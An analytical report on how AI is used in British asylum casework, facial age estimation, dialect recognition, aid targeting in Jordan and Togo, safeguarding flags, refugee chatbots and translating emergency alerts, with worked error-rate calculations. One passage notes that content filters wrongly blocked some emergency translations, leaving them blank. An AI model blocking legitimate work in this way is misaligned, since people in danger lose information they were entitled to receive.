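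Many caseworkers are also new. Between April 2024 and May 2025, 882 decision-makers left, an annual rate of 42%. They had typically been in the role for about 11 months. Some had started without having to show they could analyse evidence. In July 2025 managers raised productivity targets although no main decision-making unit was meeting its quality target.

These findings support arguments both for and against using AI. Verfassungsblog, a blog on constitutional law, notes the argument that AI could reduce error and unequal treatment in a field prone to bias and arbitrariness. Human casework is uneven enough to leave plenty of room for improvement. But inexperienced caseworkers who are short of time are more likely to rely on an AI summary and less likely to notice what it leaves out.

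The AI summary doesn't replace the caseworker's decision, so its errors add to the caseworker's unless the caseworker catches them or the summary reveals something the caseworker had missed. The fact that 22% of summaries failed, while 38% to 46% of decisions missed the quality standard, therefore doesn't show that the AI is better.

### Should Britain suspend the tools?

The Home Office's main defence is that a caseworker still decides each claim. Ministers say that the AI summary is only an aid, that nobody can use it to decide a claim, and that staff must read all the evidence before deciding. Regular quality checks assess whether the caseworker considered every document. The department also says, according to UA.News' *ORG says UK Home Office secretly uses AI*, that trained specialists make the decisions and that it plans to publish updated results. A minister told Parliament, in an answer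 on Parallel Parliament, that the Cabinet Office had reviewed and agreed to the methods of the pilot evaluation.

This is a good defence if caseworkers really do read every transcript in full. They would notice most factual errors in a summary, and omissions would do little harm because caseworkers would find the missing facts in the transcript. Faster decisions would also help applicants, who often wait in uncertainty for more than six months. Suspending an approved tool may also lead staff to use an untested one. Zur Zeit quotes Tuckett as saying that inspectors found signs of improper use of Copilot and ChatGPT in decision letters and interviews.

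Open Rights Group wants the Home Office to suspend both tools, help affected applicants, and commission an independent audit. It argues that the department introduced the tools without adequate testing, quality control or training, and has given contradictory accounts of this. Applicants don't learn that AI summarised their interview. The Home Office hasn't published its instructions to the model, has released only redacted data protection assessments, and plans no independent audit. The department told Illingworth's sources that the tools are still in early deployment. A legal opinion the group commissioned concludes that aspects of the Home Office's use of the tools are probably unlawful.

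Some arguments in Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) are weaker than others. It warns that a model trained mostly on English-language, Western sources may misinterpret people whose first language isn't English. That is plausible, but the model reads the interpreter's English, so some of those errors would occur without the model. The group also found that monthly decisions since April 2026 were about 42% lower than a year earlier, and that the average time from interview to decision had risen by 29%. These figures cast doubt on the promised efficiency but don't show that the tools slowed decisions, because staffing and the mix of cases may also have changed.

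The disagreement is about whether caseworkers read the transcripts. Illingworth argues that the tool saves time only to the extent that the summary replaces the record, because the 23 minutes saved had been spent reviewing transcripts. That goes a little too far, since a caseworker who returns to a case after several weeks may find the important passages faster with a summary and still read everything. But saving a third of the time without skipping anything would be surprising, and the quality check can't establish whether a caseworker read the whole transcript.

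The Home Office could test whether caseworkers miss facts that an AI summary leaves out. It could take closed cases, remove one decisive fact from each summary, and ask some caseworkers to decide with the summary and others with only the transcript. Detecting a fall from 95% to 85% in the share who find the fact would take about 140 cases in each group, or 420 hours of work at 90 minutes a case. If the tool saves 23 minutes on each of 115,394 decisions, it saves about 44,000 hours a year, so pausing it for three months to run the experiment would lose about 11,000 hours.

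Pausing the summarisation tool during the experiment seems reasonable. If caseworkers read the transcripts, the Home Office loses some time but gains strong evidence for its position. If they don't, the pause prevents wrong refusals that nobody would otherwise notice. The department could keep using the tool during the experiment if caseworkers read the transcript first, but it would still lose most of the time saving.

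The case for suspending policy search is less clear. Caseworkers must open the full country note, and specialists can check a few hundred common questions against the notes without examining anyone's file. Restarting the tests and publishing the error rate might be enough. If the rate were high, policy search should be suspended too.

These checks are needed even though applicants can appeal. In the year to June 2026, Britain granted protection in 38% of initial decisions, which leaves tens of thousands of people who might appeal. Eastern Eye's *Experts raise concerns over AI use in immigration tribunals* reports a backlog of 104,400 asylum appeals, nearly double the number a year earlier. It also reports that immigration judges have been trained to use Microsoft's Copilot to summarise evidence, though they may not use it for analysis. If a judge also relied on a summary, a fact left out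 of the summary used for the initial decision could be left out again on appeal.

### Estimating age from a face

Many young asylum seekers have no documents proving their age. If an official treats a 16-year-old as an adult, she may have to share a room with adult strangers, and she loses the schooling, social worker and other protection a child would get. If an official treats a 22-year-old as a child, he may live or study with much younger children and put them at risk. Officials therefore can't protect children by always believing or always doubting applicants.

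The Home Office plans to use facial age estimation from 2027. The software estimates a person's age in years by comparing a photograph with patterns it has learned from faces of known age. Human Rights Watch's *The UK’s Discriminatory AI Experiment on Child Refugees* (2026) says that the estimate will only advise human decision-makers for now, and that the Home Office's own tests found the technology performed worse for some groups, notably Africans. Human Rights Watch and 62 other organisations have asked the department to halt the plans.

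British shops and bars already use the technology for age-restricted sales. An error there is usually harmless, because a customer who looks too young can show identification. Officials want an estimate when a refugee has no papers, so the refugee can't correct an error in the same way.

In tests published in 2024, the US standards institute NIST found that the best algorithms misjudged age from visa photographs by about three years on average. That figure covers many ages and doesn't measure the British system's accuracy near 18. The table shows what an average error of three years would mean if the errors followed a bell curve, with overestimates and underestimates equally common. In one column, anyone with an estimate of 18 or more is counted as an adult. In the other, the threshold is 23.

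| True age | Wrong result with a cut-off of 18 | Wrong result with a cut-off of 23 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 21% treated as adults | 2% treated as adults |
| 16 | 30% treated as adults | 3% treated as adults |
| 17 | 40% treated as adults | 6% treated as adults |
| 19 | 40% treated as children | 86% treated as children |
| 20 | 30% treated as children | 79% treated as children |
| 25 | 3% treated as children | 30% treated as children |

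No cut-off reliably separates children from young adults. The higher one protects most children from being placed among adults, but most 19- and 20-year-olds would pass as children. The software can help identify people who are clearly adults, but officials need the least help with those cases. It is close to useless for deciding whether someone is 17 or 19.

A consistent error for one group would be worse. If the software overestimated the age of young people from one region by an average of two years, it would classify 60% of their 17-year-olds as adults with a cut-off of 18, and 14% with a cut-off of 23. Human Rights Watch doesn't give the size or direction of the difference for Africans. The Home Office should publish the size and direction of errors by nationality and sex for people aged 15 to 21. Its test photographs should include people who have just arrived, since exhaustion and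 hardship may make a teenager look older.

The software should be compared with officials who judge age by appearance and demeanour, which is also unreliable. Tuckett's inspection didn't cover the teams that handle unaccompanied children, so it provides no baseline for this comparison. Software may make smaller errors than border officials, and the Home Office could find out by testing both on young people whose age later became certain. Human Rights Watch opposes any use of the technology for these decisions. It also fears that officials will gradually come to treat an advisory tool as authoritative, which is a reasonable concern given automation bias.

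Without such a comparison, the safest use would be narrow. If an official was about to treat someone as an adult but the software estimated their age as below 23, social workers would do a full assessment. Until they finished, the young person would stay in accommodation suitable for a child, but apart from younger children. The software's estimate would never be a reason to treat someone as an adult. This approach would need more social workers and more accommodation, and a government that wants the technology mainly to speed up removals is unlikely to choose it.

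### Dialect recognition in Germany

Germany's migration office has used software since 2017 to check where applicants without documents come from. The applicant speaks for a couple of minutes, and the software estimates which dialect of Arabic they are speaking. The office treats the result as one indication among others. Officials have put the software's error rate for Arabic at roughly 15%, though later versions may be more accurate.

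Suppose 1,000 people say they are Syrian and 900 of them are. If the software is wrong 15% of the time in both directions, it contradicts 135 of the real Syrians and 85 of the other 100. Of the 220 people it contradicts, 135, or 61%, told the truth. An interviewer who knew only that the software is right 85% of the time would probably assume that most of them had lied.

Dialects don't follow borders. Someone who grew up near a frontier or spent years in exile may sound as if she came from the neighbouring country, and she may change how she speaks so that an interpreter can understand her. A mismatch between her speech and her stated origin is a good reason to ask where she went to school and who taught her to speak, but a poor one to withdraw the benefit of the doubt.

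## Using AI to allocate aid and to identify people in danger

There is rarely enough aid for everyone who qualifies, so agencies compare households and help those that seem worst off. A family can lose its food aid even if its situation hasn't improved, because the agency has less money or thinks other families need it more. An asylum claim, by contrast, should be decided on its own merits, however many other people apply.

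### How a household becomes a score

UNHCR and its partners in Jordan have used the Vulnerability Assessment Framework to compare refugee households since 2014. The framework is not AI, but an AI tool added to it would inherit its data and categories. According to UNHCR's *Vulnerability Assessment Framework* (2022), an interviewer visits a family, either for a survey or because the family has appealed for help, and asks about things like rent, debt and illness. The framework turns the answers into more than 70 indicators and grades each from 1 (low vulnerability) to 4 (severe). It then combines the grades into one score for each area of life, such as health or shelter, using weights chosen by experts and field staff. Agencies that give out cash use a separate score from a World Bank model that predicts how much the family spends.

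One of the indicators is the number of dependants for each adult who can work. Children, people over 60 and adults with a disability or chronic illness count as dependants, and a ratio of 1.8 or more is severe. Two healthy parents with three children have a ratio of 1.5. If the father is chronically ill, the ratio rises to 4, because one adult supports four people. But if he has never seen a doctor and tells the interviewer he is well, the recorded ratio stays at 1.5.

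The spending score can also miss debt. UNHCR's *Vulnerability Assessment Framework* (2026) reports that 93% of refugee households are in debt and that households consistently spend more than they earn. A family that buys its food on credit may spend as much as one that lives on wages, so a model that predicts spending can rate them as equally well off. The framework also records debt, but an agency that looks only at the spending score will miss this.

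Asking more questions doesn't necessarily make it easier to tell who needs aid. UNHCR's *Vulnerability Assessment Framework Population Survey for Refugees, 2025* (2026) has 1,076 variables in its household file alone, including how many days in the past week the family ate sugar. Yet the survey leaves out most refugees without an active UNHCR registration, and one person often answers for the whole household. Some people may also exaggerate their hardship to get aid.

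Interviewers asked one randomly chosen adult in each household about safety, attitudes to violence against women, and mental health, and skipped these questions if they couldn't ask them in private. This was the right rule, but it means that a woman whose husband won't leave the room has no chance to answer. Her household's file will show what it pays in rent and how much rice it ate, but not whether he is a danger to her.

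### Counting the families left out

Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 households are in extreme need and an agency has aid for 2,000. If the agency's ranking identifies 70% of the households in extreme need, the aid reaches 1,400 of them. The other 600 are exclusion errors, and their places go to 600 households that need help less. The ranking is still much better than a lottery, which would leave out 1,600 households in extreme need on average.

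If half of the 600 households wrongly left out appeal and 80% of those succeed, 240 get aid and 360 do not. To pay for the 240, the agency has to hold back 12% of its places at the start or take aid from families that already receive it. A perfect appeals panel would add only 60 more households, while 240 more would get aid if all 600 appealed and the success rate stayed at 80%. The agency would therefore help more families by finding those that didn't appeal than by improving the panel.

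The agency could visit a random sample of the 8,000 households it turned down. In a sample of 400, it would expect to find about 30 in extreme need, and could then estimate that it had left out roughly 420 to 840 such households in total. Few agencies could visit everyone they refuse, but this one could learn from 400 visits whether its ranking is working.

### Phone records in Togo

In 2020 the government of Togo, which had no register of poor households, used machine learning to decide who in rural areas would get emergency cash during the pandemic. *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2022) describes the two steps. A model first used satellite images to estimate the wealth of each canton, the smallest administrative district, and the government chose the poorest 100 of 397. A second model, trained on surveys to link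 patterns of phone use with poverty, then estimated the wealth of each phone subscriber.

There was enough money for 29% of people in those cantons. The researchers used a phone survey of 8,915 people to calculate how many of the poorest 29% each method would have left out:

| Method | Exclusion error | Left out of every 2,000 poor people |
|---|---|---|
| Phone records and machine learning | 53% | 1,060 |
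| Poorest occupations | 59% | 1,180 |
| Poorest prefectures (larger districts) | 61% | 1,220 |
| Poorest cantons | 67% | 1,340 |
| Lowest spending on calls and texts | 68% | 1,360 |
| Lottery | 70% | 1,400 |
| Informal workers, the programme's original rule | 78% | 1,560 |

The phone model left out fewer poor people than any other method available to the government, but it still missed more than half. The comparison with the original rule favors the model because the government had designed that rule for people in the capital who lost work in the lockdown, not for the rural poor. The survey also identified the poor by estimating their spending with a formula instead of measuring it. The formula explains about 48% of the variation in spending, so the true errors could be larger or smaller.

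Aiken and colleagues also simulated a nationwide programme, using an earlier survey that did measure spending. The phone model left out 50% of the poorest, compared with 48% if farm workers were paid first and 37% under a formula based on up-to-date household surveys. A later study in Bangladesh, by some of the same researchers and others, also found household surveys more accurate than phone records, though phone records were cheaper for large programmes. Phone data are therefore most useful in an emergency, when there is no time to visit people, and a government should compare them with a simple rule before paying for a model.

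Models also go out of date. When the Togo model or its phone data were about 18 months old, the share of recipients who were actually poor fell by 10% to 14%, which removed most of the advantage over choosing by district. UNHCR and the World Bank built their first spending model for Jordan in early 2014, but agencies did not agree that it was outdated until 2021.

The National's opinion piece *Should we trust AI with humanitarian aid?* (2026) warns that AI trained on historical data will treat forgotten crises as low priority because they were neglected in the past. The Togo model avoided this problem because it was trained on poverty surveys rather than records of who had received aid before.

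In Togo, many people were left out before the model ranked anyone. About 40% of eligible people tried to register by phone, and 72% of those succeeded, after four attempts on average. At those rates, of 2,000 poor people who had a phone and the required voter card, about 800 would have tried to register and 576 would have succeeded. The model, which found 47% of the poor, would have chosen 271 of them. Raising the model's rate to 60% would increase that total to 346, while raising the share of people who tried to register to 60% would instead increase it to 406. This assumes that the steps are independent and that there is money for everyone chosen, but it suggests that helping people register can reach more poor people than improving the model.

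The researchers tested only households with phone records and found that the model didn't wrongly exclude women more often than men. But in rural areas, 33% of women owned a phone, compared with 71% of men, so the programme as a whole could still leave out more women.

### World Bank-funded targeting in Jordan

Jordan's government also ranks its own citizens to decide who receives cash aid. Human Rights Watch's *Automated Neglect* (2023) examines Takaful, a programme financed by the World Bank, and argues that its algorithm threatens people's rights. *Jordan* (Toh and Braunschweiger, 2023) explains that the algorithm uses 57 indicators, including household size and whether the family owns a car, livestock or a business. A car that no longer runs could make a family look better off than it is.

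Interviews with families can reveal problems of this kind, but not how common they are. To measure the exclusion error, someone would have to survey a random sample of households, including those the programme refused, as the researchers did in Togo.

Much of the gap in coverage is due to the size of the budget, not the ranking. The programme was due to reach about 120,000 households in 2023, while about 580,000 were living below the poverty line, according to Human Rights Watch (2023). A better ranking could have changed which poor families got the money, but even a perfect one would have left out about 460,000 households.

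The World Bank says that Jordan's National Aid Fund, which runs Takaful, supported 97,000 households a month in 2018 and 220,000 in 2023, and that no other programme in the region covers more of the poorest. But the fund's cash budget grew 2.4 times in roughly the same period, so these figures don't show that the new ranking is better than the one it replaced. Janz and Nimeh (2025) found that Jordan's cash transfers improved school enrolment but had limited success in raising families' income or assets. These results help in judging the value of the money, but not whether the right families got it.

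Human Rights Watch (2023) wants Jordan and the World Bank to phase out this kind of targeting and move towards universal social protection. A formula would then no longer exclude people, but paying every household in Jordan even Takaful's lowest rate of 40 dinars a month would cost about 1.15 billion dinars a year, nearly five times the fund's 2023 cash budget. A universal benefit for young children or old people would be cheaper, and officials would only need to check each person's age.

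When the budget is fixed, ranking people has a clear advantage over paying everyone equally. For a $4 million programme in Togo, Aiken and colleagues calculated that any of the ranking methods they tested could do more good than giving about $26 to everyone who registered, as long as the government chose the right number of recipients. A universal scheme could still be better if it attracted a larger budget, which may happen when taxpayers also receive the benefit. This is unlikely for refugees, because their aid comes mostly from foreign donors.

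The World Food Programme has used both equal cuts and ranking in Jordan. In the refugee camps it gives everyone 15 dinars a month for food, 35% less than in 2023. An equal cut like this excludes nobody but may leave everyone hungry. The agency also cut the number of people it helps in the country from 465,000 to 410,000 in the second half of 2023, and suspended aid for another 100,000 in July 2024. Ranking families to decide who keeps aid protects the poorest only if the ranking can identify them.

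### When software looks for people in danger

Some tools look for signs that a particular person is in danger, such as a child whose carer beats her, a woman with a violent husband or a worker held by traffickers. UNHCR's *AI Approach* lists detecting online gender-based violence among the agency's uses of AI, but gives no error rate for it.

False alarms are likely to outnumber real ones here too. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 people who write to an aid agency are in danger. If software flags 90 of those 100 and 5% of everyone else, it produces 585 flags, of which 495 are false. Checking all 585 at 45 minutes each would take about 440 hours.

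Some of the best evidence on such tools comes from US child-welfare hotlines like the one in Allegheny County. The economists Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills ran a randomised trial elsewhere in the country and found that fewer children went to hospital with injuries when hotline staff could see an algorithm's risk score. The result is encouraging because the trial measured harm to children, not just agreement with experts. But US hotlines have years of official records and trained staff who can visit a family. In a refugee camp with one social worker, the same tool might achieve much less.

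Checking random messages that the software didn't flag will reveal few misses, because only about 1 in 940 comes from someone in danger. An agency would do better to test the software on its own closed cases, with identifying details removed, because caseworkers already know what happened in them.

### How a flag can put someone in danger

A flag creates a record that may not have existed before. A woman who has told nobody about her husband's violence may not know that software has inferred it from her messages. If he reads the agency's reply on a phone they share, or a neighbour mentions that an agency car stopped outside, he may attack her. A wrong flag can also lead to violence, because a man who learns that an agency suspects him may blame his wife. Sharing a trafficking flag with the police can get a victim without papers arrested or deported.

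A leak can expose many people at once. In February 2022 a British official accidentally sent out a spreadsheet with details of almost 19,000 Afghans who had applied to move to Britain, many because they feared the Taliban. The government discovered the leak only in August 2023, and secretly relocated thousands of people as a result. A later official review concluded that being on the list was unlikely to be enough to make someone a target. AI was not involved, but a list of people it had flagged as in danger could leak in the same way, and would include people who had never asked for help.

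Data sharing makes this harder to prevent. More than 30 organisations can access data from Jordan's vulnerability framework, which spares families repeated interviews. If an agency stored safeguarding flags in the same files, staff at all of those organisations might be able to see them. Agencies should therefore keep flags in a separate system that only caseworkers can open, and set a date for deleting them.

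### From a flag to help

The following sequence limits these dangers:

1. **Detect.** The software sends the caseworkers the message that triggered the flag. It doesn't contact anyone else or change the person's aid score.
2. **Hand over.** A trained caseworker who understands the person's language reads the exchange and decides whether there is reason for concern.
3. **Seek consent.** The caseworker contacts the person in a way she has said is safe, without mentioning abuse in the opening message. Once she confirms that she can talk, the caseworker explains what help is available and asks what she wants.
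4. **Act within a set time.** The caseworker arranges the help she has agreed to and checks that it arrived. If she refuses, the caseworker tells her how to get in touch later and closes the flag.

The time limits below are suggestions and not an established standard:

| Sign of danger | A caseworker responds within | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal thoughts or a threat happening now | 5 minutes | An on-call supervisor gets an alert |
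| Violence at home, with no immediate threat | 24 hours | A supervisor takes the case |
| Possible trafficking or child abuse, with no immediate threat | 24 hours | A supervisor takes the case |

Consent can't be an absolute rule. Someone may be about to die, a child may be too young to decide, and the parent who would normally consent may be the abuser. Some countries also require staff to report certain crimes. The agency should settle these exceptions with local child-protection and legal specialists before launch, and tell people about them before they write anything.

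An agency shouldn't use AI to flag people in danger unless it has enough caseworkers to review the flags, because a flag that nobody reads exposes a person to danger without helping her.

### What refugees tell chatbots

People will disclose abuse and suicidal thoughts to chatbots built to answer questions about registration or food aid. In UNHCR's latest survey in Jordan, nearly three in four adult refugees had some level of depression. The International Rescue Committee, an aid organisation, has been testing chatbots that give displaced people practical information. Undark reports that these chatbots refer complex or sensitive questions to staff.

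That handover is the most important part of the design. The National describes Razia, a Rohingya refugee in Bangladesh whom the authorities had wrongly removed from a food register. A chatbot passed her problem to a person who could decide her case, and she was back on the register within a day. The article also describes Azmat, an elderly man who lost his aid because he couldn't update his biometric data. He had no way to reach anyone who could decide his case. The article gives no source for either story, so they serve only as illustrations.

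In 2025 a team led by Ryan McBain of RAND, a US research institute, asked each of three general chatbots 30 questions about suicide, 100 times per question. The chatbots mostly answered the safest questions and declined the most dangerous ones, as clinicians would want, but were inconsistent on those in between. Newer models may do better, but the questions were direct and in English, while a refugee may only hint at what she means, in a dialect the model handles less well. An agency should ask native speakers to write realistic disclosures, including indirect ones, and count how many the chatbot passes on to a person.

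The chatbot also needs staff at night. If messages arrive evenly through the week, 76% come outside a 40-hour working week. When no caseworker is available, the chatbot should say so plainly and give a local emergency number that staff have recently checked. A promise that someone will reply soon could lead a person in danger to wait for help that isn't coming.

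## Writing and translating alerts with AI

A flood warning can reach every phone in time and still fail because it doesn't tell people which streets to leave. A usable alert has six parts, and a language model or image generator can lose or invent any of them:

| Part | What people need to know | How AI can get it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | Who sent the warning | A chatbot repeats the warning without naming the agency |
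| Hazard | What is coming and how likely it is | A translation turns "expected" into "possible" |
| Place | Whether they are in the danger area | An image generator invents towns or moves roads |
| Time | When the danger starts | A chatbot presents a seasonal forecast as a warning for tonight |
| Expiry | When the warning stops applying | A chatbot repeats last week's alert without its end date |
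| Action | What to do and where to go | A translation confuses a doorway with a door |

People also leave parts out of alerts. Grist, a US environmental news outlet, describes one that a New Mexico county sent about flooding on the San Juan River. The alert told people to evacuate and mentioned a park that was open for "people and pets, RV", but it didn't say who had issued it, where the flood was or who had to leave. Disaster researcher Jeannette Sutton used a model built by the startup EM1 to rewrite it. Within seconds the model produced a version that named the county and warned people not to walk or drive through floodwater. It left marked blanks for the location and the evacuation area, which a worse model might have made up.

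The new version was much better, but it dropped the mention of RVs, from which people living in motor homes may have learned that they could bring them. It also had no expiry time, so someone who saw a forwarded screenshot the next day couldn't tell whether the order still applied. Most of the improvement came from restoring missing parts, and a form with required fields would have done that without AI.

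### Officials who draft with AI

The best argument for AI drafting is that officials often write unclear alerts. In 2016, one California county called the evacuation for a wildfire "voluntary" while a neighbouring county called it "mandatory". After the Thomas Fire of 2017, Santa Barbara County told people in a voluntary evacuation zone to be ready to leave, when most of them should have left immediately. A mudslide then killed 23 people. Better wording might not have saved all of them, since some didn't want to evacuate twice in a month.

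Small offices also have few staff and little practice at sending alerts. Rob Dale, who runs emergency management in a Michigan county, thinks AI would probably do better than someone who last sent an alert 15 years ago and is now dealing with a chemical leak and a ringing phone. He would let a chatbot draft the alert but would decide himself whether to send it. Executives at EM1, which supplies an AI model for this work, say it already outperforms almost any emergency manager, but none of the company's roughly 100 customers yet uses it to automate extreme-weather alerts.

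Inexperienced officials would gain the most from good AI drafts, but they are also the least likely to notice errors in them. In October 2026, after Hurricane Isaias hit the Gulf Coast, a meteorologist told Laura Myers of the University of Alabama about a chatbot-made graphic that a county emergency manager had published. It showed where the hurricane might bring a "sting jet", a narrow stream of extreme wind that meteorologists usually associate with storms outside the tropics. Myers told Grist that the manager wanted people to focus on the risk in his county, but that the graphic was not meteorologically accurate. The story is third-hand, and Grist doesn't name the county or report whether anyone acted on the graphic, so it is evidence that such mistakes happen but not of how much harm they do.

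Before the hurricane arrived, Mobile County's emergency manager urged residents to rely on trusted sources such as the National Weather Service (Duggins, 2026, *Alabama emergency manager urges residents not to use social media for updates*). This is good advice only if official sources check what they publish. In January 2026, a National Weather Service office posted a wind forecast for Idaho that included the non-existent towns of "Orangeotild" and "Whata Bod". The post stayed up from Saturday to Monday. Mellen reports in *‘Whata Bod’* that the agency confirmed AI had made the base map.

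The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Is it AI?* (2026) describes a Georgia county's map that showed suspected arson fires but put roads in the wrong places. The county wouldn't confirm whether AI had made it. A professor asked Microsoft's Copilot to map the same fires and got a map that looked very convincing but had similar mistakes.

Agencies should keep using maps in their alerts. Homeland Security Newswire's *Innovative Study Tests How People Respond to Flood Warnings Under Pressure* reports an experiment in which 746 people played a game with simulated phone alerts. Those who saw a map of the expected flooding responded correctly 77.8% of the time, compared with 57.7% for a commonly used infographic, and they decided about two seconds faster. If people act this readily on a map, a false one is especially dangerous. Staff should therefore plot the warning area with mapping software, using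 the coordinates in the official alert, because an image generator can produce something that looks like a map without using real locations.

Most emergency agencies don't permit staff to use generative AI, but experts told Grist that many use it anyway, often through personal accounts. An approved tool that only fills in templates would probably be safer than a ban that staff ignore, but it should not make alerts so easy to send that false alarms increase.

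### What goes wrong in translation

Translating a warning by hand takes time that people may not have. The US weather service reported in 2023 that its Spanish-speaking forecasters had needed an hour to translate hurricane information, and that AI had cut this to less than ten minutes.

Ayvazyan, Hao and Pym (2026), in *Generative AI translations in high-stakes emergency messaging*, tested what readers understand from such translations. They had ChatGPT translate Australian earthquake instructions, which are standing advice and not a live alert, into Chinese and Spanish. Then they asked 62 Chinese-speaking and 55 Spanish-speaking students what the translations told them to do:

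| English instruction | Problem in the translation | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Do not use a doorway | Spanish: "door" instead of "doorway" | 44% |
| Do not use a doorway | Chinese: no mention of the frame | 66% |
| Hold on | Spanish: can mean holding on to oneself | 79% |
| Proceed cautiously (when driving) | Spanish: most readers took it as "keep being careful" | 25% |
| Keep a simple list of what to do | Chinese: sounds like a list of pending tasks | 46% |

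The most common mistake was one of the least dangerous, because drivers who misunderstood "proceed cautiously" would stay parked. But a person who shelters in a weak doorway could die. So could someone who lies face down in the open, and about half of the answers accepted that as a meaning of the Chinese for "drop".

These error rates are higher than ordinary texts would produce, because the researchers deliberately concentrated the problem passages. ChatGPT has also improved since it made the translations in October 2024. By April 2025 it was translating "doorway" correctly into Spanish, though the problem with "drop" remained. The result for human review is more worrying. When the Spanish-speaking students were given the English text and corrected the translation themselves, only 13% changed the word for "door", even though they were studying languages and had just answered a question about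 that sentence.

Automatic quality scores can also miss such errors, because a wrong noun that misleads the reader can barely change the score. *Is Machine Translation Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (Bansal, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) measured how closely machine translations of pandemic information matched human ones. GPT-4o, the model behind the "door" error, scored 73 out of 100 for Spanish on one of the paper's four measures, where 45 counted as the minimum for a usable translation.

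The scores are more useful for identifying languages in which machine translation fails altogether. In May and June 2026, Bansal and colleagues tested five commercial providers on 36 languages. Major languages such as Arabic, French and Swahili had at least one usable system. Among the languages with the least training data, only Khmer and Lingala had a usable system for translation from English, the direction an English-speaking agency needs for its warnings. Somali, Hausa and Amharic were borderline at best.

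Quality can also fall without notice. Google's score for Somali into English dropped from 58 in 2023 to 37 in 2025, then recovered to 59 in 2026. OpenAI's content filters wrongly blocked some of the translations, so an agency's software should check that a translation isn't blank.

Even a fluent translation can make a danger sound less serious. Ticona and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *LLM-Powered Automatic Translation and Urgency in Crisis Scenarios*, compared urgency ratings for crisis scenarios in English and in machine translation. Some scenarios rated "critical" in English were rated not urgent in translation. The study had only two human raters each for Spanish, Greek, Bengali and Hindi, and different people rated the two versions of each scenario, so differences between raters may explain some of the changes. PreventionWeb mentions a worse error from a Swiss test, in which mistranslated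 evacuation advice directed people towards the danger.

Researchers disagree about what machine translation should be compared with. *LLMs in the Real World* (2026), a paper on translated text messages to US emergency lines, objects to comparing it with no translation at all, because callers are entitled to a qualified interpreter. *Understanding and Improving Machine Translations for Emergency Communications* (Hajek, Pym and colleagues, 2024) argues in effect that comparing it with human translation overlooks how urgent emergencies are. The right comparison depends on the service. Human translation is a fair standard for a call centre that can ring an interpreter, but not for a town that has 25 minutes' warning of a flood and no time to commission a translation into Dari.

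Hajek and colleagues advise against publishing uncorrected machine translation except as a last resort. They found potentially life-threatening errors in emergency messages in Chinese, Dari, Greek and Spanish, and none of the 18 people they interviewed preferred the uncorrected versions. They recommend that certified translators prepare templates before any emergency.

*Evaluating the fully automatic multi-language translation of the Swiss avalanche bulletin* (Winkler, Kuhn and Volk, 2014) describes how Swiss forecasters built German avalanche warnings from a set of 110 sentence patterns with selectable parts. Professionals had already translated every part into French, Italian and English, so the service could publish all four languages at once without proofreading the translations. Over two winters, the system produced nearly 2,000 danger descriptions in each language. Readers could distinguish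 them from older descriptions written and translated by hand only 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. All the forecasters were very satisfied with the system. Avalanche bulletins are unusually repetitive, but most flood warnings are repetitive too.

### One alert, from official text to correction

Suppose the river town sends this alert half an hour after midnight: "Town council: The river is expected to flood Mill Lane and Quay Street from 04:00 on Saturday 10 October. Leave before 03:30 and go to the school gym. Valid until 12:00 on Saturday." A language model translates it into Spanish, with five errors:

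| Part | Faulty Spanish | What a reader understands | Correct Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issuer | (missing) | Anyone could have sent this | Ayuntamiento |
| Hazard | El río podría inundar | The river might flood | Se espera que el río inunde |
| Place | callejón del Molino y calle del Muelle | Streets whose names appear on no sign | Mill Lane y Quay Street |
| Time | desde las 04:00 del sábado 10 de octubre | From 04:00 on Saturday 10 October | (no change) |
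| Action | Salga a partir de las 03:30 y vaya al gimnasio de la escuela | Leave from 03:30 onwards and go to the school gym | Salga antes de las 03:30 y vaya al gimnasio de la escuela |
| Expiry | (missing) | No end time | Válido hasta las 12:00 del sábado |

A program that compares names, dates and times with the official alert would catch the missing issuer, the translated street names and the missing expiry. It would miss the most dangerous error because 03:30 appears in both versions, but the Spanish version tells families to start leaving at that time, when the streets should already be empty. It would also miss the change from "is expected to" to "might".

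If a translator had prepared the sentence "Salga antes de las ___" ("Leave before ___") ahead of the rainy season, the model could not have changed "before" to "from". Software would only have had to insert the time, and the program could have checked that step completely. Templates and automatic checks therefore work best together.

### Asking a chatbot about tonight's flood

People also ask chatbots directly whether they are in danger. In the six-country test described in Mail & Guardian, systems including ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Perplexity received questions of this kind. Hezron Ochiel, a Kenyan communication researcher, invented situations involving families in Ghana, Kenya, Malawi, Mozambique, Nigeria and Tanzania. In some, water entered the house at night or the phone was nearly out of battery. Others involved conflicting evacuation advice, a person who had difficulty moving,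 or an alert that might be out of date.

Most of the 36 answers told families to move children away from the water, seek higher ground and avoid obvious hazards. But some presented seasonal forecasts or old alerts in ways readers could mistake for a current local warning, and some gave emergency contacts without verifying them well enough. For example, forecasters expected a wetter than usual October to December in parts of Somalia, southern Ethiopia and north-eastern Kenya. A chatbot that replies "heavy rain is expected in your area" may be right about the season, but a parent who asks at ten at night will probably think it means tonight.

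Ochiel calls the study exploratory, and he didn't test the platforms evenly. His article appears to be the only published account, and it doesn't give the number of answers with each fault. A fault that appeared in none of the 36 answers could still affect up to 8% of answers overall.

The chatbots may also overlook local sources. iAfrica's *When AI Cites Local Sources on African Crises, Who Else Gets Cited?* describes Ochiel's earlier study, which asked about subjects such as hunger and displacement in ten African countries. Only 60 of the 1,083 verifiable citations led to organisations based in the country concerned. If chatbots also neglect national sources during a flood, they will often miss the weather service that issues the warnings.

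In the best answers in the flood test, the chatbot said it couldn't confirm a current warning and directed the user to an official source. Saying "There is no warning for your area" instead could make users think they are safe, when the chatbot may only have failed to find the warning. The chatbot should still give basic safety advice, because a family with water in the kitchen needs to move upstairs whether or not an official warning exists.

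### A procedure for AI-assisted alerts

1. **Prepare templates.** Before the season, the agency writes a short message for each hazard and action, with compulsory fields for the issuer, place, time and expiry. AI can suggest wording at this stage, because there is time to check it. Professionals translate the fixed text, and speakers of each language explain what they would do after reading it.
2. **Fill only the fields.** During an emergency, software copies the names and times from the official alert. A language model may help to choose a template or find the details in a forecaster's notes, but it doesn't write new instructions. If the exact streets are unknown, the message names the whole warning area.
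3. **Check automatically.** An ordinary program compares every field with the official alert. If something differs or is missing, the system uses a general message that people have already translated.
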